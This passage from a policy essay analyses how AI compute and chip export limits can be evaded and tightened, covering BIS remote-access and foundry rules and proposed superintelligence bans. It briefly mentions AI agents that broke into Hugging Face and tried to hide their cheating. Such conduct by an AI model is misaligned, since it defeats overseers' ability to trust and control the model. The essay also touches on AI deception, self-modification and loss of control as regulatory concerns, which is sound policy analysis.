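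A purpose clause for AI would therefore need to cover open redesign expressly, as well as disguise. It could forbid a developer to divide, relabel or relocate training if one of the developer's main purposes was to stay below the limit and the finished model has the abilities the limit was meant to prevent. Alder, the invented company that registered one long training run as three products, would meet both conditions and so break the rule. The clause would not apply in the version where Alder trained a single model with better methods, because Alder did not divide, relabel or relocate any training.

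The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. The definition covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty also lists chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors check, but a chemical can be an illegal weapon without being on a list.

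That breadth proved useful in 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Novichoks were not on the lists, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Governments agreed to list them the following year. Chlorine is not listed either, because industry uses so much of it. The treaty organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. The definition covered that attack but did not prevent it. Inspectors also give unlisted chemicals much less attention.

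The reference to types and quantities lets inspectors check more than a person's stated intentions. An AI law could include a similar reference. If a company claimed to recommend clothes to shoppers but ran 50,000 top-end chips with the fast links needed for training, it would have to explain why. But a test of intention works better for deliberate misuse than for accidents. A developer can train a model for a lawful purpose and then lose control of it, so a ban meant to prevent loss of control has to apply whatever the developer intended.

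### Adding the parts together

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. To stop people from avoiding a report by splitting a large sum, banks must add together all the cash one person deposits or withdraws in a day. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to "structure" transactions to evade the reports. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of five days stays under the daily threshold but can be convicted of structuring if prosecutors prove that the purpose was to evade the reports.

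US law bans structuring, which means splitting transactions to evade the $10,000 reporting threshold, but proving that purpose has caused problems both for prosecutors and for people with lawful money. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, which made the offence much easier to prove. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the government had seized money for structuring alone, and found that in about nine out of ten the money came from lawful business. One Michigan grocer had kept his deposits below $10,000 because his insurance covered no more cash than that. In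 2019 Congress restricted such seizures.

British rules against splitting a business to avoid value added tax (VAT) do not require proof of motive. A business must charge the tax once its annual sales exceed a threshold, now £90,000, so a café owner might register the food and the drinks as separate businesses to stay below it. Tax officials can order that the two count as one if they are closely bound by financial, economic and organisational links. Officials also had to show that avoiding the tax was a main reason for the separation until Parliament dropped that condition in 1997.

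*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2021), a study of tax records by Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, found that British firms still bunch below the VAT threshold. A rule against artificially splitting a business cannot stop its owner from turning away customers or hiding sales.

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule used a running total for chips. Companies in most countries could import a small quantity each year without a licence, but had to tell BIS when they reached the year's maximum, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The maximum was roughly 1,700 H100s, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A yearly total stops a buyer from getting around the limit by placing many small orders. But CSIS pointed out that a company that had used up its allowance might buy through another company, and that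 BIS relied heavily on buyers' own reports. The government abandoned the rule before anyone could find out how often companies would buy through others.

### How the November 2026 rule counts computing power

The remote-access rule that BIS issued during the Megaspeed scandal is the most elaborate attempt so far to write anti-evasion clauses for AI. It addresses a gap that BIS itself had approved. The agency advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore generally rent one in another country.

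The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing power to covered customers. Covered customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case.

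A large amount means more than 12,000,000 of what the rule calls aggregate TPP, the combined total processing performance of the chips. For H100s, that gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

so 757 chips are within the limit and the 758th exceeds it. At 40% of their top speed, 757 H100s would take just under 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 had about 2.7 times as much computing power as the rule allows.

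The rule also counts chips across "linked data centers", because a data-centre company could otherwise divide them among several buildings. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents a Chinese developer 300 H100s at each of four sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 1,200 and the company needs a licence. If they are not, each site is well below the limit. Like British VAT law, the rule depends on the connection between the parts, so BIS does not have to prove why anyone divided them.

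The rule also still applies to the chips after the original sale. If a data centre in Thailand imports 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later begins renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster note that this requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original export, so selling the chips to a new owner does not remove it.

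Another clause narrows an exemption for products assembled abroad. American export rules normally ignore a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, usually no more than 25%. A $10 million system containing $2 million of these parts would be under that limit, at 20%. Under the new rule, a company that knows of a forbidden use can no longer rely on the exemption, however small the American share.

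All of this depends on what companies know, but US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and a company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. The new rule also requires suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from the covered countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Since 2023, the controls on chip sales have included a requirement based on a customer's parent company instead of its address. BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, because its retreat from the Diffusion Rule had confused exporters, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

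A company might still move its chips to a country that enforces the rule loosely. To discourage this, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-headquartered companies there are exempt as long as exporters file regular reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The government can add countries to the list, and it has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export controls on those that tolerate evasion.

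The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served covered customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works.

### The margins that the rule creates

Each of these clauses needs its own boundary. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count the sites together, and to consider separating the computing power they sell to covered customers from the rest. Separating customers can help enforcement, because it makes clear who uses which chips. But a company could also run its sites independently so that they no longer count as linked.

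Separation of that kind hinders training more than inference, because training depends on fast links between chips, while a company answering users' questions can run a copy of the model at each site. The test for linked data centres is therefore better suited to concerns about training than to concerns about inference, much as the 2023 chip limits were.

It also matters whose computing power BIS adds up. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, the total is 1,000, but no customer has more than 100. The rule's introduction refers to "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the way the rule adds up computing power as issues companies should comment on before the 19 January deadline.

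The rule measures chips by TPP, which does not count memory speed, so it shares another weakness of the chip controls. A data centre can offer covered customers as many H200s as H100s (757), although the H200 reads its memory 43% faster. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat. But operators can run a language model on the same chips by loading different software, so BIS would need records of how operators use their chips as well as how many they have.

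A company can also move its headquarters. A Chinese founder who moves to another country with the same engineers and investors may no longer be a covered customer, depending on how BIS judges the move. But these remaining loopholes are narrower than the one BIS closed. Before November, a Chinese company could rent as many chips as it could pay for, while each remaining route costs money or leaves records that an investigator could follow.

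### Products that do the same job

When a law names a product, a seller can offer something slightly different that serves the same customers. In the 1980s, American drug dealers hired chemists to alter banned drugs just enough to make them legal. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a substance intended for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a heavily restricted drug and its effect, or the effect the seller claims for it, is similar or stronger.

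Courts have generally upheld the Act, but it has been awkward to use. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found it unconstitutionally vague as applied to one drug, after experts disagreed about whether the drug's structure was similar enough to that of a controlled substance. Sellers labelled packets "not for human consumption" to stay outside the Act's terms. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or the features that made it an analogue.

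Chemists can vary the opioid fentanyl in thousands of ways, so the government eventually banned a whole family of related molecules. The ban began as a temporary measure in 2018, and Congress made it permanent in 2025. The family-wide definition was more precise than "substantially similar" and easier to apply. Congress's audit office reported in 2021 that police were finding far fewer new members of the family. But nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the ban didn't cover, became more common over the same period.

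An equivalent clause for AI should compare what products do, since two models with similar designs can have very different abilities. For chips, it could require a licence for any chip that performs a published set of AI tasks at least 80% as fast as a chip above the limit. The H20 would meet that threshold when writing text for one user, but not when training a large model. Officials would have to decide which tasks matter before writing the clause, a step that would have exposed the gap in the 2023 rule much sooner. The April 2025 letter on the H20 took a rougher version of this approach by also covering other chips with the H20's bandwidth.

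The law could cover any model that matches a restricted one on specified tests, however little computation its developer used. Such a clause would deal with capability creep as well as gaming. As with any direct test, though, nobody could apply it until the model existed.

### Making the seller show that a chip is allowed

An official who has to prove that a product is forbidden often depends on evidence held by the company that made it. A presumption instead treats the product as forbidden until the company shows otherwise. Since June 2022, for example, US customs officers have presumed that any goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour. Within about three years they had stopped more than 10,000 shipments worth over $3 billion. They later released thousands of these, often because the importer showed that the goods had no link to the region. The presumption made importers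 trace their suppliers, but it also delayed a lot of lawful trade.

BIS adopted a presumption for chips because the foundry that manufactures a chip may not know how fast the final product will be. Many companies design chips but hire a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to manufacture them, and sometimes a third company to package the finished silicon. Customers can misstate the product's speed, and contracts may prevent the foundry from examining the design. CSIS cites TSMC-made chips that ended up with Huawei as an example of how Chinese companies can use intermediaries.

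Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. That warning level itself became a threshold. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits. It also described how a customer might order a piece of silicon with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a product that exceeded the limits. A product with two pieces of 45 billion transistors each, for example, would have 90 billion.

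The 2025 rule starts from facts that a foundry can check for itself, so a customer can no longer change a chip's legal status just by describing it differently. If a logic chip is made with the "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one, or has non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence for export to any country, as the law firm WSGR explains. The foundry must also presume that the chip is for data centres. A chip can otherwise escape the worldwide requirement if nobody designed or marketed it for data centres, as another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, points out.

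The foundry can overcome the presumption if a trustworthy party vouches for the chip. BIS keeps lists of approved designers and approved packaging companies, and it gives temporary "authorized" status to some other designers that meet set criteria. A packaging company, or a foundry that does its own packaging, can vouch that the finished chip has few enough transistors. According to CSIS, the limit is about 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year of export and whether the chip contains high-bandwidth memory.

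BIS now in effect checks a few hundred companies instead of every design, which is much more practical, but the presumption covers a great many harmless chips. CSIS note that a chip far too slow to be restricted could still be refused export if its maker cannot find an acceptable party to vouch for it. BIS must also vet everyone who applies. In April 2026 it moved the application deadline for designers from that month to 31 December, partly to give itself more time, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The November rule then gave designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

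Regulators could use a similar presumption for training compute. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 30 days can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The law could presume that a developer with such a cluster had used all of that compute to train one model, unless its records showed otherwise. This would give honest developers a reason to keep good records and remove any benefit from deleting them.

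### Orders to a single company

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular product or customer by sending it an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, more than a month before BIS published its first AI chip rule. In November 2024 Reuters reported that BIS had sent TSMC a similar letter, ordering it to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS issued the foundry rule two months later.

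A letter can stop shipments within a day, so a company has no time to deliver its stock early or redesign the product. The agency can use one to block sales while it writes a rule for everyone. Without such a rule, rivals can still sell the same thing, and outsiders may not know exactly what the agency has forbidden. Letters are also easy to withdraw. In late May 2025 BIS used them to restrict sales of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a trade understanding.

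The government was slow to act on the H20, so officials may not use a power to act quickly even when they have it. An AI law could let a regulator order a named developer to treat a model as above the limit while testers examine it. If the order expired after, say, 90 days unless the regulator published its reasons, other companies would learn how the limit might apply to them, and officials would find it harder to maintain a private bargain.

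### What breadth costs

Under a broad clause, a company may not find out whether its product is legal until officials decide. Cautious companies will stay well clear of the line while bolder ones go closer, so the clause can place the heaviest burden on the companies least likely to cause harm. Companies also base their plans on official advice. Morrison Foerster's guide says that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, which would be a problem for anyone who had relied on the agency's 2009 advice.

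Broad drafting causes the most difficulty where a company's staff could go to prison. A wilful breach of US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and the Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. American judges allow more vagueness in rules for businesses and in offences where prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew what they were doing. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by attaching criminal penalties to the precise numerical threshold and milder remedies to the broad clause. An official could then use the broad clause to refuse a licence or stop a sale, and prosecute only people who ignored the order.

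Advance rulings also help. BIS already lets exporters ask for an advisory opinion, and a developer could describe a planned training run and ask whether the rule would cover it. But the regulator would need staff to answer these requests, and CSIS doubted that BIS could enforce even its January 2025 rules, which depend on up-to-date records of who holds which chips.

The origins of the November rule raise a further doubt about clauses that depend on judgement, which will be only as strict as the people who interpret them. An agency can apply a number even if it dislikes it. According to Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule's 132 pages and directed the agency to issue them. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

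### A number backed by a standard

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow compared precise rules with broad standards in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply, because officials settle the details beforehand instead of in each case. Precise rules therefore make most sense for things that happen often. Companies ship AI chips by the hundred thousand, too many for a hearing on each one. But few companies train the most advanced models, so a regulator could judge those models individually.

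A law can also combine the two, with a number for ordinary cases and a standard for products designed around it:

| | Number alone | Standard alone | Number backed by a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The 2023 chip limits | Britain's general anti-avoidance rule | The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption and power to designate models |
| Can a company predict the result? | Nearly always | Often not | Usually, except just below the number |
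| A product designed to sit just below the number | Legal | No number to sit below | Legal unless it defeats the law's purpose |
| Capability creep | Weakens the limit | Covered if the standard concerns ability | Covered if the standard concerns ability |
| Work for officials | Measurement | Judgement in every case | Measurement, and judgement in a few cases |

The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a general clause against abuse lets specific rules stay simple, because drafters no longer have to anticipate every scheme. In 2023, BIS added a limit on performance density to stop one expected workaround, but it missed another, Nvidia's H20 chip. If a general standard had backed its numerical limits, BIS could have dealt with the H20 without first finding a third metric.

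The effect on bunching depends on how likely officials are to use the standard. In the earlier example, crossing a limit of 100 cost a firm 400, k was 2, and every firm whose best product scored up to 120 moved down to the limit. Now suppose that officials have a 30% chance of treating a product at 100 as if it had crossed. Moving down then saves the firm only 70% of the 400, or 280, so it is worthwhile only if

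x* − 100 < √(2 × 280 ÷ 2) ≈ 16.7

Firms whose best products score between about 117 and 120 now cross the legal limit openly and accept the duties. This change is modest. Ideally, a product that kept the danger low would face much less than a 30% chance. The larger benefit would come from firms no longer expecting to profit by replacing what the law measures with something it doesn't measure.

Evidence from tax suggests that anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance, though it is somewhat indirect. In *Tax planning by multinational firms*, an OECD working paper, Johansson, Skeie and colleagues (2017) compared companies across countries and found less profit shifting where such rules were stricter. They also warned that strict rules may cost companies more to follow. Countries with strict rules may also have better tax inspectors, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the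 wording of the rules. Court records are a poor substitute for such comparisons, since they leave out schemes that companies dropped because of the rules.

The effects of narrower rules are clearer, and they include the substitution that broad clauses are meant to prevent. Some countries limit the tax deductions that a multinational's subsidiary can claim for interest on loans from the rest of its group. *The impact of thin-capitalization rules on the capital structure of multinational firms* (Buettner, Overesch and colleagues, 2012) examined German companies' foreign subsidiaries and found that these limits reduced borrowing within the group. The subsidiaries then borrowed more from outside lenders, whose loans the limits did not cover.

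## How proposed bans on superintelligence place and protect the line

No AI limit now in force forbids building a model, but several proposals would. These proposals put the prohibition line in very different places and protect it in different ways.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* outlines a ban on superintelligence, controls on its "precursors" and a first step toward an international agreement.

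No government has taken up the other plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

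| Proposal | What it aims to prevent | Numerical limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill (US) | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | None for the ban; a temporary pause from 10^25 operations | Introduced in Congress |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Superintelligent AI | None in ControlAI's outline | Introduced in Parliament |
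| MIRI draft | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training; approval needed from 10^22 | Draft treaty |
| *A Narrow Path* | General AI that is superhuman at a wide range of tasks | 10^27 FLOP | Policy plan |
| *Keep the Future Human* | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and superintelligence | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 operations per second for running a model | Policy plan |

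### Which humans, and which tasks

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, they published only a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition seems to have narrowed before they introduced the full text 20 days later. Stan (2026) describes it in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* as covering a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026) also reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that a system must exceed human ability. Under that wording, a system that only matches human ability would be legal.

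Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose an agency tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks. The model beats the average adult at 85, the average professional in the relevant field at 60, and the best specialist at 15. If "most tasks" means more than half, the model is superintelligent compared with average adults or professionals, but not compared with the best specialists. The agency could also change the result by changing the list of tasks, since nobody knows whether the law should count accountancy as one task or 20.

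Leading chatbots very probably beat the average adult at most written tasks already. They are more closely matched with professionals. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to the bill's definition of superintelligence. A company that announced it had built AGI in that sense might therefore be admitting to breaking the law.

An official would be reluctant to outlaw products that millions of people use every day. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would even supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Officials would find it much easier to decide that "human performance" means the best experts and that "most" means nearly all. When a slightly better model arrived, its developer could cite that reading as a precedent, and officials might compare the model with the last one they had allowed. A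 very broad definition could therefore forbid less than a narrower one that officials were willing to enforce.

Drafters could avoid much of this by naming the human comparison group and publishing the tests. To keep existing models legal, they could exempt those models by name and version, which would leave the definition unchanged for later models.

The American bill also covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it scores on other tasks. This is closer to the sponsors' concern. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill is meant to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Nobody can safely test for the ability to destroy or disempower humanity by letting a model try, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

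The bill lists some of these lesser abilities as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, instead describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A duty to watch for these characteristics would not by itself forbid anything, but a ban on them could make much of the present industry illegal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that they thought might help a novice make a weapon, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating.

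ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. When the sponsors introduced the bill 20 days later, Casar said that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. How much the public would lose depends on which systems the definition covers. People would lose tools they rely on now if it covers systems already on sale, whereas the benefits lost by banning only systems well beyond today's are speculative, though they could be very large.

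### Systems that stop just short

A ban on reaching human level gives developers a reason to stop just below it and leave the last step to someone else. For example, a company could release a model that falls short of human level on the official test but reaches it once a customer adds some software or a little extra training. The sponsors anticipated this in their September summary, which also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Press reports on the introduced bill leave the phrase out of the definition, perhaps because the drafters removed it or because reporters were paraphrasing.

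The phrase is useful, but "easily" needs a measurable definition. Officials could give testers $1 million and 30 days to improve a model, and treat the model as superintelligent if the testers succeeded. Officials would also have to decide whether testers get the developer's own tools or only those available to customers.

Such a rule would deal with some capability creep, because methods for improving finished models get better over time. A model that no one could easily upgrade in 2027 might be easy to upgrade in 2029, and its owner would then possess an illegal system without having changed anything. If the owner had published the weights, nobody could recall every copy. The law would need to let owners surrender or restrict a model without punishment when its status changes.

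The sponsors' summary also sets out penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), employees could also be barred from the industry for ten years, and the new department would get complete access to laboratories' computer systems and buildings. This access would help investigators find out why a company had stopped at a particular point.

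The word "circumvent" would cover Alder, the invented company that split one training run into three. It is less clear whether it covers a company that trains a single model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the 10^25 at which the pause starts. That company is obeying the rule, and the lower total may make its model less dangerous. Because the penalties include prison, this uncertainty is much more serious than it would be in tax law.

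The pause would start at once, before the department that would write the detailed rules existed. Until then, developers might have to guess whether synthetic data or a later round of reinforcement learning counts toward 10^25. According to Stan, the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Opponents of AI could therefore prolong the pause by holding up appointments, while a president who disliked it could end it by rushing through weak rules and declaring the department ready.

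### MIRI's two lines

The MIRI draft uses two limits to deal with developers crowding just below the line. It forbids training above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors monitor it. A developer can still stop at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but officials will have seen the plan and watched the run. In the EU, by contrast, developers just below the limit only have to keep track of their own totals.

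Developers who want to avoid inspection would instead keep their training runs just below 10^22. That is much less dangerous because a model trained with that much computation has had only a hundredth of what the ban allows. Officials would still have to add up successive runs on the same model, since 100 unapproved runs could bring it to the upper limit.

Post-training has its own, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP because the agreement would let people keep using existing models, some of which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Without the lower limit, a developer could legally spend almost 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning for one of those models. The result could be much stronger than any model the developer could legally train from scratch.

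The draft also includes a presumption against unauthorised work, so a country caught doing unapproved training could not rely on inspectors being unable to prove what the training was for. As with the US presumption about advanced chips, the party with the records has to provide the explanation.

To support these limits, the draft would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At 40% of their top speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a single unmonitored site could therefore train secretly in the monitored band, but reaching the forbidden level would be impractical. A group that linked 50 such sites could in principle reach 10^24 in about 37 days, though slow connections would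 lengthen that. Governments would depend on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales to find such a group.

Neither limit on training covers the computation a model uses when it answers. Aguirre's plan does, by capping it at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. The cap would stop a company from making up for a smaller model by running it on an enormous scale, but it would not prevent the many dangerous tasks that might need far fewer chips.

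### Restricting research on better methods

A fixed training limit permits stronger models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into better methods. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, half the rate in the more recent study by Ho and colleagues. Even at that rate, ten years of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. Training a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would then take 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 12 hours. Monitoring data centres could hardly enforce an agreement that might have to last for decades.

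A single discovery could also cause a sudden jump in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials might have little warning of such a jump. A different approach to AI could need so little computation that no limit on training computation would matter.

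The draft would therefore forbid research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Developers in the monitored band could use only approved methods, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar algorithm would have reason to suspect forbidden research. The restrictions would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. *A Narrow Path* takes a related approach and would forbid using AI systems to improve other AI systems.

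A ban on research brings back the problem of defining a line in words. Engineers who make a driving system learn from less data may have found a method that also works for language models. They may not know this at the start, and a company that does know could describe general research as work on cars. Officials would have to judge individual projects in a field where useful methods spread quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting computation alone would leave research open as another route to superintelligence.

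Some proponents of a ban expected enforcement to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it would prohibit, and governments could interview them. That assumption has weakened since 2025. METR found in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. If AI systems can do more of the work, fewer trained people need to take part, and interviews will reveal less.

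The same development undermines the draft's focus on training. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. They thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. A year later, Anthropic declared that its own threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met, though it based this on models it expected. A government adopting the treaty now would probably need much stricter rules on running existing models than the draft provides.

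### How far below the danger to draw the line

MIRI's training limit is a thousand times lower than the limit in the other two plans. Part of the reason is that, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They also think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

Suppose experts agree only that the danger begins somewhere between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, and that it is equally likely to begin in each tenfold step of that range. The table shows the chance that a limit would permit a dangerous model, at first and after 15 months, when efficiency growing sixfold a year has lowered the range about tenfold. It also shows the cost of a training run at the limit, if an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed.

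| Limit in FLOP | Cost of a run at the limit | Chance of permitting a dangerous model at first | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | None | None |
| 10^25 | $14 million | None | 1 in 3 |
| 10^26 | $140 million | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion | 2 in 3 | Certain |

With these invented figures, only a limit of 10^24 is still safe after 15 months, with no margin left. The case for a low limit is strong if the harm would be irreversible. But a low limit would forbid training runs that a start-up or a university could afford, most of which would probably produce nothing dangerous. The approval requirement covers runs that cost as little as about $14,000.

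A low limit also creates more opponents. A limit of 10^27 restricts only a few companies, though these are rich and, as Olson's theory would predict, well placed to lobby. A limit of 10^24 also restricts thousands of smaller companies, along with hospitals and laboratories whose complaints would draw more sympathy. Each time officials refused a harmless project, opponents would have another argument for raising the limit.

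A low limit would look even more arbitrary when compared with existing models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues, and anyone can download it. Under the treaty, people might go on using R1 while a developer who trained a safer replacement with the same computation would be breaking the law. Better training methods have since eased this problem. Even if training efficiency only triples each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 should match one that needed about 8 × 10^24 when R1 came out in January 2025. But the treaty would therefore now permit models more capable than some that were above its limit when its drafters chose it.

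A high limit is easier to adopt, but it restricts less as training becomes more efficient. When *A Narrow Path* proposed a limit of 10^27 FLOP in October 2024, few if any models had reached it. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year since then, the same limit now permits models that would have taken nearly 50 times as much computation to train in 2024. If it has grown threefold a year, the factor is about 11. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a company could stay at the frontier for some time without reaching the limit.

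Countries outside a ban would add to the pressure on any limit. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The American bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but its pause would not depend on them. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Their objection would get stronger the longer foreign developers continued. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

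### Who can move the line, and how fast

A limit on training compute weakens if nobody changes it, so the power to amend matters nearly as much as the original number.

| Law or proposal | Who can change the limit | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Its technical body in an emergency; otherwise the Executive Council, by consensus | At once, but for only 30 days without the council's approval |
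| Sanders–Casar bill | The Secretary of the new department, for "advanced" AI; Congress, for the definition of superintelligence | At the Secretary's pace, or by a new law |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Usually after a three-month objection period, which can double |
| SB 53 | California's legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | By a new law |

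The MIRI draft allows the fastest response in an emergency. If researchers found a method that made training five times as efficient, the draft's technical body could cut the limit immediately. The cut would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council agreed by consensus to keep it. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could respond quickly, and it would start with only two members, the United States and China. Either government could therefore veto an extension if it wanted to use the new method under the old limit.

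According to Wilkins, the American bill would let the Secretary adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as technology changes. The department could then keep up with better methods, but a Secretary who opposed the law could also raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^28 and exempt nearly every developer without asking Congress. BIS used similar discretion when it raised the chip limits in January 2026 without public comment. The definition of superintelligence would be safer from such changes because it is in the statute, though the department would still decide how to interpret it.

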